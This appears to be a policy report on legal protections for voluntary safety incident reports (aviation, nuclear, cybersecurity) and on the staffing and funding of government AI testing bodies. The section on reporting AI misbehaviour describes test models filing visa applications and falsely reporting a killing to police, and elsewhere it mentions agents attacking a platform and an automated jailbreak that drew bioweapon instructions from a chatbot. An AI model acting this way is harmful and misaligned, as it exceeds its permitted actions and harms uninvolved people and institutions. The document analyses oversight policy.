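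Part 193 protects information only after the FAA finds that people supply it voluntarily, that disclosure would discourage them from doing so, that the information concerns safety or security, that it helps the agency do its job, and that withholding it is consistent with that job. According to FAA slides, the agency has designated the ASAPs for this protection, as well as programmes in which airlines analyse flight data or report their own violations.

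Once the FAA has designated information as protected, it refuses requests for it under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that gives the public access to federal records. It may share the information with another agency only if that agency explains in writing why it needs the information for safety or security and promises, for each request, to protect it and restrict access (Code of Federal Regulations' *What does it mean for the FAA to designate information as protected?*). These conditions partly solve the problem of divided authority.

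The written rules also list exceptions. The FAA may disclose protected information for a criminal investigation or to correct a continuing danger, and it may publish summaries without names to justify a new rule (Code of Federal Regulations' *Will the FAA ever disclose information that is designated as protected* (2001)). If the FAA receives a subpoena, it asks whether the company objects. Unless both agree to release the information, a court has to order the release.

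Courts have ordered the release of such reports. In August 2006 a Comair jet crashed while taking off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, killing 49 people. In the litigation that followed, a federal judge upheld an order to release Comair's ASAP reports, reasoning that Congress could have protected them but never had. In 2012 Congress exempted many voluntary safety reports from freedom-of-information requests, but that exemption alone does not keep them out of a lawsuit.

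The Flight Safety Foundation, which publishes AeroSafety World, campaigned for stronger protection after the Comair ruling. It and others estimated that about 98% of the information from voluntary programmes would disappear if participants faced prosecution and penalties. These groups were arguing for a change in the law, and the magazine does not explain how they reached the figure. An independent review in 2008 supported their general point, finding that both airlines and regulators thought most of the information would never surface without voluntary disclosure.

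### When protection shields carelessness

In January 2006, a mechanic in El Paso, Texas, was killed while looking for an oil leak as the two pilots ran the aircraft's engine at high power beside the passenger gate. Within 24 hours, the pilots asked to include the accident in their airline's Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), and the program's committee accepted it before the FAA knew the cause.

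The FAA eventually sent the pilots letters of warning and recommended a $55,000 penalty against the airline. An FAA inspector, who thought the pilots' deliberate disregard for safety had contributed to the death, complained to the Inspector General. The auditors found that the FAA's representative on the committee had once flown for the same airline. He had also told the airline about the confidential complaint. The NTSB cited other causes, including poor training of contract mechanics, so the pilots may not have deserved a harsher penalty. But the committee could not have known that when it accepted their report.

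The DOT Office of Inspector General recommended excluding accidents from ASAPs, as ASRS already did. It argued that investigators examine every accident anyway, so they are unlikely to learn much more from a protected report. The government learns more by offering leniency for near misses, which might otherwise stay unknown.

ASAPs excluded apparent crimes, drug and alcohol offences, deliberate falsification and "intentional disregard for safety". The FAA's examples of such disregard were a first officer who claimed to have inspected an aircraft but had not checked the top of the wing for ice, and a mechanic who knowingly used an unauthorised lubricant to save time. The FAA did not define the phrase, and committee members told the agency that they had trouble applying it. The auditors also found that some committees treated the programme as an amnesty and considered any corrective action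 inappropriate.

Part 193 also limits its protection to the report itself. If the FAA learns the same facts from a witness, it can disclose them and act on them. A company therefore can't make damaging evidence unusable by reporting it first. A similar rule for AI would protect a developer's account of a failure, but investigators could still examine the developer's computer logs and question its staff as usual.

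### Reports from nuclear plants

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to evaluate their plants and spread lessons from failures. INPO gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reports on safety incidents on condition that the NRC did not release them without INPO's consent. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, requested the reports under the Freedom of Information Act.

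The Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information from disclosure. Under the usual test, an agency had to show that disclosure would make such information harder to obtain in future or cause substantial competitive harm. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington created an easier test for information a company supplies voluntarily. The agency could withhold it if the company would not customarily release it to the public. Reports from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) met that test.

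The campaigners warned that a regulator and an industry could use this rule to keep information from the public. The NRC had the power to demand the reports, but it could protect them more strongly if companies submitted them voluntarily. The court answered that the Act does not require an agency to use its powers in the way that makes the most information public. Four judges dissented, including Ruth Bader Ginsburg. The campaigners' worry seems justified, because the ruling gave both regulators and companies a reason to prefer voluntary reporting to a legal duty.

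The Supreme Court changed the general test for confidentiality in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a South Dakota newspaper's request for the amount each shop received in food stamps. The Court dropped the requirement of substantial competitive harm for both mandatory and voluntary submissions. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether that assurance is necessary.

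An AI developer should therefore get a written assurance before it sends a report, in case a court later decides it needed one. Even with that assurance, the exemption only keeps the report from the public. It would not have stopped the NRC from reading an INPO report and acting against the plant.

### A cybersecurity law that keeps expiring

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share signs of a cyberattack, such as the address of a hostile server, or ways of defending against one. The shared information is exempt from public-records laws and keeps any trade-secret protection it had. Companies are also exempt from antitrust liability for exchanging it with one another, and from certain lawsuits over monitoring their systems or disclosing related personal data (Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025)).

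Under the Act, agencies may use the information a company shares for cybersecurity purposes, to respond to threats of death or serious economic harm, and to prosecute some related crimes. However, regulators may not use it to take enforcement action over the company's lawful activities. Perkins Coie summarises the use limitation somewhat more narrowly, as restricting agencies to cybersecurity purposes.

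Congress gave these protections a ten-year life and has since renewed them for a few months at a time.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The original term ended, and the protections lapsed for about six weeks |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress renewed them until 30 January 2026, after which they lapsed again for four days |
| 3 February 2026 | A new law extended them until 30 September 2026 and covered the period since the original expiry |
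| September 2026 | Congress extended them until 11 December 2026 |

The February law was retroactive, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). That helped companies that had kept sharing during the gaps. But a company that found an intruder in mid-October 2025 had to decide whether to warn others without knowing whether Congress would restore the protection, let alone backdate it.

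Efforts to renew the Act have been largely bipartisan despite the short extensions, but Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has held up renewal over concerns about free speech (Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026)). The House included an extension to 2035 in its annual defence bill, and 35 business associations urged Congress to keep it. The Senate had not started debating its own version of the bill, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). In late November the Act was still due to expire on 11 December (Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026)).

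There is little evidence that the lapses reduced sharing. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) describes the practical effect of the 2025 lapse as limited, but gives no figures. Companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to renew the Act, or because they were sharing under contracts that still applied. A longer lapse could have a larger effect.

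The legal protections have not been enough to keep information flowing either. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of threat indicators shared through the department's automated system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, while the Act was fully in force. It attributed much of the fall to a federal agency that stopped contributing because of security concerns. But Wiley Rein credits the Act with enabling a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking campaign against US telecoms companies. Both accounts could be true, since companies may share less through an automated feed but more in a crisis.

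The uncertainty also affects Gold Eagle, the AI vulnerability clearinghouse that the June 2026 order created. Industry groups told House leaders the administration had made clear that Gold Eagle depended on the Act's protections. The president had therefore invited companies to join a scheme whose legal basis Congress had guaranteed only until the end of September.

The Department of Homeland Security weakened another protection in March 2025 by ending the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). US law generally requires groups that advise federal agencies to hold open meetings and keep public records. CIPAC had exempted meetings between officials and infrastructure companies from these rules since 2006, so power companies, for example, could discuss a shared weakness with the government in private. After it ended, companies could still speak to officials individually,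 but giving joint advice became legally riskier. CIPAC was easier to end than the 2015 Act because it was based on a decision by the homeland security secretary, so ending it did not require a vote in Congress.

### Reporting an AI model's misbehaviour

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its test models had interfered with outside organisations. One had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website, but officials processed none of them, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The company also said its AI had falsely reported a killing to police in Philadelphia (RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*).

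The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, created earlier that month, responded by warning the whole industry that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). They called reporting a national security duty and expected companies to cooperate with federal and state law enforcement. UA.News and RMF24 noted that the Force did not specify any penalties.

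A statement from a task force cannot create a legal duty by itself, but companies that depend on the government's goodwill may treat it as one. They would then need to know what counts as delay. For the ASRS waiver, the ten-day deadline runs from when the pilot knew or should have known of the violation. If the Force counts from the event, Anthropic was months late in reporting the first visa application, which dated from May. The delay was a few weeks at most if the Force counts from discovery, since RMF24 reports that the company detected the incidents in late September.

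Emil Michael, one of the Force's leaders, is to build a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get around a model's safeguards). The Force is also considering making reports compulsory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Jay Clayton, who chairs the Force, said the public wanted to know that the government was "the cop on the beat". He also said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible."

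Clayton is right that a developer should answer for the harm its product causes. But a company deciding how much to put in a report will also ask what protects the report. The answer differs for each of the four protections:

- **Secrecy.** The freedom-of-information exemption in *Argus Leader* would probably cover much of a report, and a criminal law restricts officials from disclosing trade secrets. California exempts the incident reports that developers must send the state from its own public-records law.
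- **Use limitation.** No published federal rule prevents the Force from passing a report to an investigator. The June order does promise protections, but they concern models that a developer lends the government for testing, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, describe them.
- **Liability.** The 2015 Act might protect a developer for sharing technical details of a break-in, if it uses the required channel and the Act is in force. It would not protect the developer from a lawsuit over the break-in itself.
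- **Security.** The Force has not explained publicly who would hold the reports or how they would guard them.

Michael's system could still supply the missing protections, since he had barely begun work on it in October. It could do so even if reporting were compulsory. A 2022 law will require infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, probably from early 2027 (National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026)). The law exempts these reports from public-records requests and, with some exceptions, bars regulators from basing enforcement on information obtained solely from the reports. However, both cyber laws mainly help victims of an attack to report it, whereas an AI developer whose model breaks into someone else's system is more like a pilot admitting a mistake.

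Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* quotes Clayton comparing his approach to aviation, where the government promoted both the industry and safety. But pilots send their reports to an agency that cannot punish them. Developers would report to a body that the FTC's chairman helps to lead, and an FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI revealed its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, so it was not a punishment for that disclosure, the company's best known. Still, a developer could reasonably fear that its next report would be used in the investigation.

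The Justice Department set up its own task force in a memorandum of 13 October. The task force coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI and is the department's main point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force, according to the National Law Review. A company's report could therefore reach prosecutors quickly. The June order had already directed prosecutors to give priority to cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The main federal hacking offences require intent, so a developer that lost control of a model by accident probably faces less risk of prosecution than these measures suggest.

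The Justice Department's task force could also help companies that report. It can ask prosecutors to notify it before they open an investigation or seek charges, which would let it prevent one office from undermining another's promise. But the memorandum provides only for notice, and the National Law Review found no separate requirement that the task force approve these steps. The task force is also due to write guidance on prosecutions and on how to judge companies' compliance efforts. That guidance could state what credit a company gets for a prompt and honest report.

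NASA's system would need changes to work for frontier AI developers. Removing a pilot's name from a report usually hides who made the mistake, because thousands of pilots might have made it. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so a report about an unusual escape could identify the developer even without its name. Developers would therefore have to rely more on a use limitation than pilots do. The exclusion for accidents would also need adjusting. The Philadelphia police would have known that they had received a false report, but they might not have known that an AI model sent it, so the developer's disclosure would still tell investigators something important.

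### Agreeing with rivals to slow down

Sharing information with competitors carries a different legal risk. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to cooperate in slowing development, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots filed a proposed nationwide class action alleging an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of their subscriptions, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

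According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs object to rivals deciding together to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself. Their complaint cites a July statement in which senior employees of several companies acknowledged intense pressure not to slow down alone. The companies could use the same statement to argue that individual restraint is unrealistic, but US antitrust law doesn't generally excuse an agreement because competition is dangerous. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that four public expressions of support amounted to an agreement.

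Amodei had foreseen the problem and suggested that the government issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Both could be right about different activities. Two companies that share information about how a model escaped have a good argument that they are making their products safer without restricting competition, while an agreement to release new models less often looks much more like a cartel.

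The 2015 Act exempts the exchange of cyber threat information from antitrust law, so it might cover some of the first kind of conversation, but it would not cover an agreement on pace. The Justice Department can also issue a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge a plan, but the letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs, who brought the September lawsuit. A full waiver would need an act of Congress.

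The signatories' regular meetings under the White House Accord add to this exposure. Crowell & Moring note that private plaintiffs, state attorneys general, federal regulators and foreign authorities were investigating AI companies more aggressively by October. Developers might therefore ask the government to say which safety discussions it supports, send an official to them and keep a record. These steps would not guarantee a defence in court, but they would help developers show that they had discussed safety rather than how to divide the market.

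## What staff, money and skills does a government need to keep its side?

A government that promises a prompt, confidential and useful review needs specialists, secure facilities and computing power in place before the company hands over its model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) roughly halved its approval times in the 1990s by using industry fees to hire staff, but the deadlines attached to the fees may have made some decisions worse. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, relied heavily on Boeing employees to certify the 737 MAX and missed a fatal flaw. Among the AI testing bodies, UK AISI has the most money and the EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers. The US body, CAISI, has about $15 million a year, no basis in statute and, as of November 2026, no permanent director. On rough assumptions, it could run about two full 30-day reviews at once.

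### What each promise requires

| Promise | What the government needs |
|---|---|
| An answer by day 30 | Evaluators who are free on day one, reserved computing power and test software that already works |
| Confidentiality | Secure computers and buildings, vetted staff and a log of who has seen what |
| A useful reply | Specialists who can judge whether an attack or a recipe would work in practice |
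| Equal treatment | Enough people to test rival models to the same depth |

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at UK AISI trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make a biological weapon. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it complied. A test like this requires engineers to write the attack software, computers to run it and a biologist to judge whether the instructions would work. Without the biologist, the agency could tell the developer that its safeguards had failed, but not how serious the failure was.

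Testing AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, takes even more labour. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent testing, told AP in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that evaluators have to look at every step an agent takes, because an agent can make a serious mistake and still reach a correct final answer. He said there was still no standard process for doing this.

An agency can't acquire most of these things during the review. Security clearances often take months, so an expert hired when the model arrives may still be waiting for one when the 30 days end. The agency also has to decide where the model will run. If it stays on the developer's servers, government staff cannot leak the model weights, but the developer may be able to watch the tests. If the government runs the model itself, it can keep its test methods secret, but it needs a computing centre that can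 keep out foreign intelligence services.

### How the FDA bought faster reviews

In 1962 Congress gave the FDA 180 days to decide on an application for a new drug. The agency routinely took far longer, because the law set a deadline but didn't provide the staff to meet it. Drugs submitted in 1987 took an average of 33 months to be approved, according to a 1995 report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

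The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies for reviews. In return, the agency set performance goals in letters to Congress and began publishing yearly reports on whether it had met them. By 1997 it was to act on 90% of standard applications within 12 months, and on 90% of priority applications, which were for drugs that might offer a significant advance, within six. The goals covered only timing, so the FDA could meet them by approving a drug, refusing it or listing what the company still had to fix.

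| | Early 1990s | 2001–02 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal for 90% of standard applications | None tied to fees | 10 months |
| Staff working on drug reviews | About 1,300 | About 2,300 |
| Median approval time for standard new drugs | 27 months | 14 months |

The staffing and approval figures come from a second GAO report, *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002). Approval times are longer than the goals because they include the months companies spend correcting rejected applications.

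The fees were not the only cause. GAO's earlier report found that the average had already fallen to 19 months for applications submitted in 1992, before most of the new staff had arrived. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003), by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, found that reviews got faster when the FDA had more staff, and that it made little difference whether fees or taxes paid for the staff. If so, an AI agency could get the same benefit without charging fees, as long as Congress gave it the money to hire staff.

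Congress designed the FDA's drug review fees to add to public money. The agency may collect them only if its regular funding for drug reviews stays above a set level. But GAO found that the agency had cut staff and resources for other activities, partly to maintain the required spending on reviews. Until 2002, the FDA also could not use the fees to monitor the safety of drugs already on sale. A similar rule for AI might fund tests before a model's release but leave no staff to monitor it afterwards.

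A deadline can also affect the decision itself. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals bunched in the weeks just before the FDA's deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn by their maker for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later carrying the FDA's most serious warning. Few drugs are ever withdrawn, so these estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

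FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and the link was no longer statistically significant when they used the agency's own records. A larger 2012 analysis by Carpenter and other colleagues, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, again linked approvals just before a deadline with more safety problems.

The evidence that deadlines can harm decisions is reasonably good, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Difficult drugs may take longer to review, but if that explained the pattern, drugs approved after the deadline should have had at least as many problems, and the studies found that they had fewer.

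AI evaluators would probably feel a similar pressure on day 29, but they are in a weaker position than the FDA's reviewers. A drug company cannot sell its product until the FDA approves it, so a late review costs the company money. Under the voluntary June order, a developer can release its model whether or not officials have finished. Overloaded evaluators may then give the developer a shallow answer or none, and the public bears much of the risk. The agency could reduce this problem by sending its most serious findings as they arise, and by agreeing with the developer in advance on when to extend the test.

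### What went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The FAA had certified the aircraft in 2017.

The FAA has long lacked the staff to check every part of every new aircraft, so it lets some employees of manufacturers inspect and approve designs on its behalf. Boeing paid and managed about 1,500 such employees, while the FAA office that supervised them had fewer than 50 staff. At first the FAA kept most of the certification plans for Boeing's 737 MAX for its own engineers, but by late 2016 it had delegated nearly nine in ten to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

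In September 2020, after an 18-month investigation, the House Transportation Committee published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, which found failures of expertise and independence.

The FAA did not properly understand MCAS. Boeing originally described MCAS as able to move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. Boeing later extended the system to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees, but key FAA staff did not learn the full extent of the change. The agency also agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. A larger team with more experience of automated flight controls might have asked how the system had changed. That team would still have needed honest answers from Boeing, which the committee accused of concealing information.

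The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA had divided loyalties. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". At least four of these employees knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. It also reported that FAA managers overruled their own engineers on other safety questions after Boeing objected.

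Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It kept delegation but gave the FAA more control:

- The FAA must approve each person whom a manufacturer chooses to act for it, and assign them an FAA adviser.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including on systems that can move the controls without the pilot's command.
- Managers who interfere with the people acting for the FAA can face penalties.
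- The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates certain decisions on new safety-critical features.

The Act also authorised money for the FAA to recruit engineers, software experts and specialists in human behaviour. Three years later, an expert panel set up under the Act found that Boeing had reorganised its certification unit in a way that left fewer opportunities for retaliation. But retaliation could still happen, for example through decisions on pay, so some conflict of interest remains as long as Boeing employs the unit's staff.

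The White House Accord also relies on delegation, since companies choose the auditors who check them. To rely on those audits, the government will need enough experts of its own to notice what the auditors miss. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked AP what role government testing would play if companies were also hiring outside evaluators. Government evaluators could check the auditors' work, and they can use secret intelligence about attackers that a private firm may never see.

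### Three AI testing bodies compared

| | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 30, inferred from press comparisons | More than 100 technical staff | About 145, of whom some 36 oversee the most capable models |
| Money | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan over two years | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | Part of the Commission's budget |
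| Pay | Well below what AI companies offer | Up to £145,000, except for senior leaders | Rigid EU scales |
| Computing power | No published figure | Priority access to public computers worth over £1.5 billion | No published figure |
| Work completed | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | More than 30 models by December 2025 | First formal information requests in August 2026 |
| Legal basis | None of its own in statute | None of its own in statute | The AI Act, with powers to demand information and access |

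The counts of completed work are not directly comparable, because one model can go through several evaluations and a test may take an afternoon or a month. UK AISI's count comes from its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

#### CAISI

CAISI appears skilled but is small. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* credits it with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. But Transformer estimates that UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding. AP puts CAISI's budget at one-eighth of UK AISI's, apparently because AP leaves out the loan.

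Leadership turnover has been another weakness. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns as CAISI director because he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July. Arvind Raman, who already runs NIST, became acting director and still held the post in November.

By October the administration had also renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce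 Department. AP reported the following month that CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Supporters of the move think it could bring CAISI more influence and money. Critics told AP that the White House might change or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Both outcomes are possible, but CAISI lacked influence where it was. Transformer reports that it played only a peripheral part in the decision to restrict two Anthropic models in June, even though it appears to have tested at least one of them days earlier. So even if a developer gives CAISI full access, the people who decide whether to restrict its models may not have read the test results.

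In late June the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte that would establish CAISI in law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The bill would authorise $20 million a year. Obernolte thinks CAISI will eventually need closer to $100 million and offered an amendment for that amount, but he withdrew it, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer reported that a House rule kept the bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee.

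An authorisation only permits Congress to spend the money, and a separate law has to provide it. Congress gave CAISI $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, even as its workload grew. The bill also calls for a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST, and some lawmakers have considered moving it to another department. The Energy Department has supercomputers and national security experience, while the Commerce Department's mission to promote growth could conflict with safety testing. A move might solve the computing problem, but developers would have to deal with another change of management.

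#### UK AISI

Funding has given UK AISI greater depth than CAISI. According to Transformer, the reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published on their mid-2026 models list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This difference is suggestive, but CAISI may have reported its findings privately, especially those from classified tests.

UK AISI also works quickly. It published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it, and broke through the safeguards on a new OpenAI model in about six hours, according to the New York Times. A full review could take longer than a week, since the institute may have had Mythos before the announcement and may have concentrated on hacking.

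The institute pays most staff no more than £145,000, and some have turned down packages worth millions at AI companies to work there. They can presumably afford the lower pay for a few years but not for a career, so the institute has to plan for regular departures. Like CAISI, it also lacks a permanent director. Adam Beaumont, a former intelligence official, has been interim director since September 2025.

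In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for the institute but did not say how many years the money would cover (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Spread over three years, it would raise the institute's annual budget by about 60%.

The institute's budget cannot secure its access to models, and it has no power to demand that access. The New York Times reports that the institute does not learn how companies train their models. The institute claims "privileged access" to developers' methods, so companies may share some information but withhold the details. In September 2026, before its tests of new American models resumed, the institute wrote that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.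 The institute's highly skilled evaluators therefore could not test an important model.

#### The EU AI Office

The European Commission has strong legal powers to enforce the AI Act but few people to use them. When those powers took effect in August 2026, the responsible unit had only about 36 people, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. One AI researcher said it probably needed more than 150, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, which attributes slow recruitment largely to the EU's rigid pay. Eight think tanks asked for 160 staff by 2030.

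AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The team will roughly double if they join the existing 36, but the two figures are so close that they may refer to the same people.

The unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, when the EU's code of practice took shape, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. Its new head, Matthieu Delescluse, has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience in telecoms policy, but no experience in AI safety. That may be reasonable for the manager of a legal team if he has specialists to advise him.

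With so few people, the office has to choose its cases. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warned it against focusing only on hacking and models escaping human control while neglecting other risks. The Commission can partly make up for its small staff by hiring contractors, and in 2025 it invited bids for technical help worth about €9 million. But it still needs enough expertise to judge the contractors' work, just as the FAA needed enough to judge Boeing's.

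### How many 30-day reviews could a team run at once?

None of the three bodies publishes how many reviews it can run at once, so this is a rough estimate. Suppose 60% of staff are available for reviews, while the rest manage, do research or write standards. Suppose also that a full review occupies nine people for the whole 30 days: three on hacking, two on biology and chemistry, two on safeguards and two engineers to run the tests. A team of T staff can then run 0.6T/9 reviews at once, rounded down. This gives two for CAISI's estimated 30 people, two for the EU's 36 and six for UK AISI's 100.

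These estimates are probably optimistic because they assume that the agency has the right mix of people. A group of 18 evaluators, with six on hacking and four in each of the other fields, has enough people in every field to run two reviews at once. If two of the four biologists and chemists leave, the group still has 16 people but can run only one full review at a time.

However, the scheme under the June order is mainly about hacking, so its reviews could be narrower. With five people on each review, CAISI could run three at once if enough of its staff had the right skills. It can also borrow evaluators from elsewhere in government, including the intelligence agencies, whose staff numbers are secret.

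Five developers had testing agreements with CAISI by May 2026. If each submitted about five models a year, there would be roughly 24 or 25 reviews. That averages two at a time, which would seem to match CAISI's capacity. But submissions do not arrive evenly. If they arrive at random, the number of reviews under way follows a Poisson distribution, and demand would exceed capacity for the following share of the time:

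| Models a year | Room for two reviews | Room for six reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8% | Less than 0.1% |
| 24 | 32% | 0.5% |
| 48 | 76% | 11% |

An agency with enough staff for its average workload would therefore still be overloaded about a third of the time. The real figure could be higher, since rivals often release models close together. To keep a 30-day promise reliably, the agency needs staff who are sometimes idle or doing work they can drop. Fire brigades need spare capacity for the same reason, but budget offices tend to dislike paying for it.

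CAISI's record gives the estimate some support. It signed its first agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, and NIST counted more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month. But NIST did not report how long the evaluations took or how thorough they were, so the count does not show that CAISI could give two developers a full review within 30 days.

### Industry fees and borrowed experts

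A full review might cost a government about $725,000, if nine people work on it for a month at $300,000 a year each, including overheads, and computing and secure facilities add $500,000. Twenty-four reviews would cost about $17.4 million, more than CAISI's entire annual funding. Frontier developers could easily afford a fee for each review, and the income would grow with the number of models. The FRONTIER Act's audit rules would apply only to developers that spend at least $1 billion on AI, and $725,000 is less than 0.1% of that. Drug companies pay the FDA over $4 million for a full application.

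A fee-funded agency's independence is harder to protect in AI than in medicines. The FDA collects fees from hundreds of companies, so it can survive the loss of one. If CAISI's five partners paid equal shares, it would lose a fifth of its fee income when one left. CAISI might hesitate to give a company unfavourable results, particularly while the programme is voluntary. Fees would threaten its independence less if Congress required every large developer to pay them, whether or not the developer submitted a model, and set the amount without regard to the results.

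The FDA's experience also suggests keeping the public involved in the negotiations. Congress has to renew the drug fees every five years, and the current programme expires in September 2027. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates new goals with industry. Since 2007 the law has required it to consult patient and consumer groups and publish minutes of its talks with companies. The renewals give industry regular leverage, but they also let Congress correct mistakes, such as the early ban on spending fees to monitor drugs after approval.

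In-kind support can create dependence too. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from UK AISI, up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The government is putting £100 million into the lab. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, and researchers may do valuable work with them. But ministers deciding how firmly to regulate the two companies will know that the lab depends on the companies' models.

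Industry also wants governments to spend more public money. OpenAI has asked American policymakers to fund CAISI better, and *Budget Bytes*, published by the British technology trade association techUK, called the extra £120 million for UK AISI a "welcome win". Companies have an interest in this funding, though that doesn't make it a bad idea. They benefit when a respected public body has tested their models, and they may also hope that good testing will make stricter regulation seem unnecessary.

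Hiring raises a similar problem, because almost everyone who has built frontier models did so at one of a few companies. Kratsios told Congress that CAISI should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", and UK AISI already does so. Such recruits understand the technology, but may go easy on a former employer or on one they hope to join next. A secondee who is still on a developer's payroll has a more direct conflict of interest, much like the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. Secondees could reasonably help to build tests or explain how a model works, but they should not judge their employer's products or see its rivals' secrets.

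Financial interests are easier to deal with, though selling them can be expensive for officials. Ian Hogarth, UK AISI's chair, sold his early stake in Anthropic after he joined. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 the New York Times reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion. Few candidates would give up gains on that scale. US law lets some federal officials postpone the tax on shares they have to sell, but it does not replace the profits they miss.

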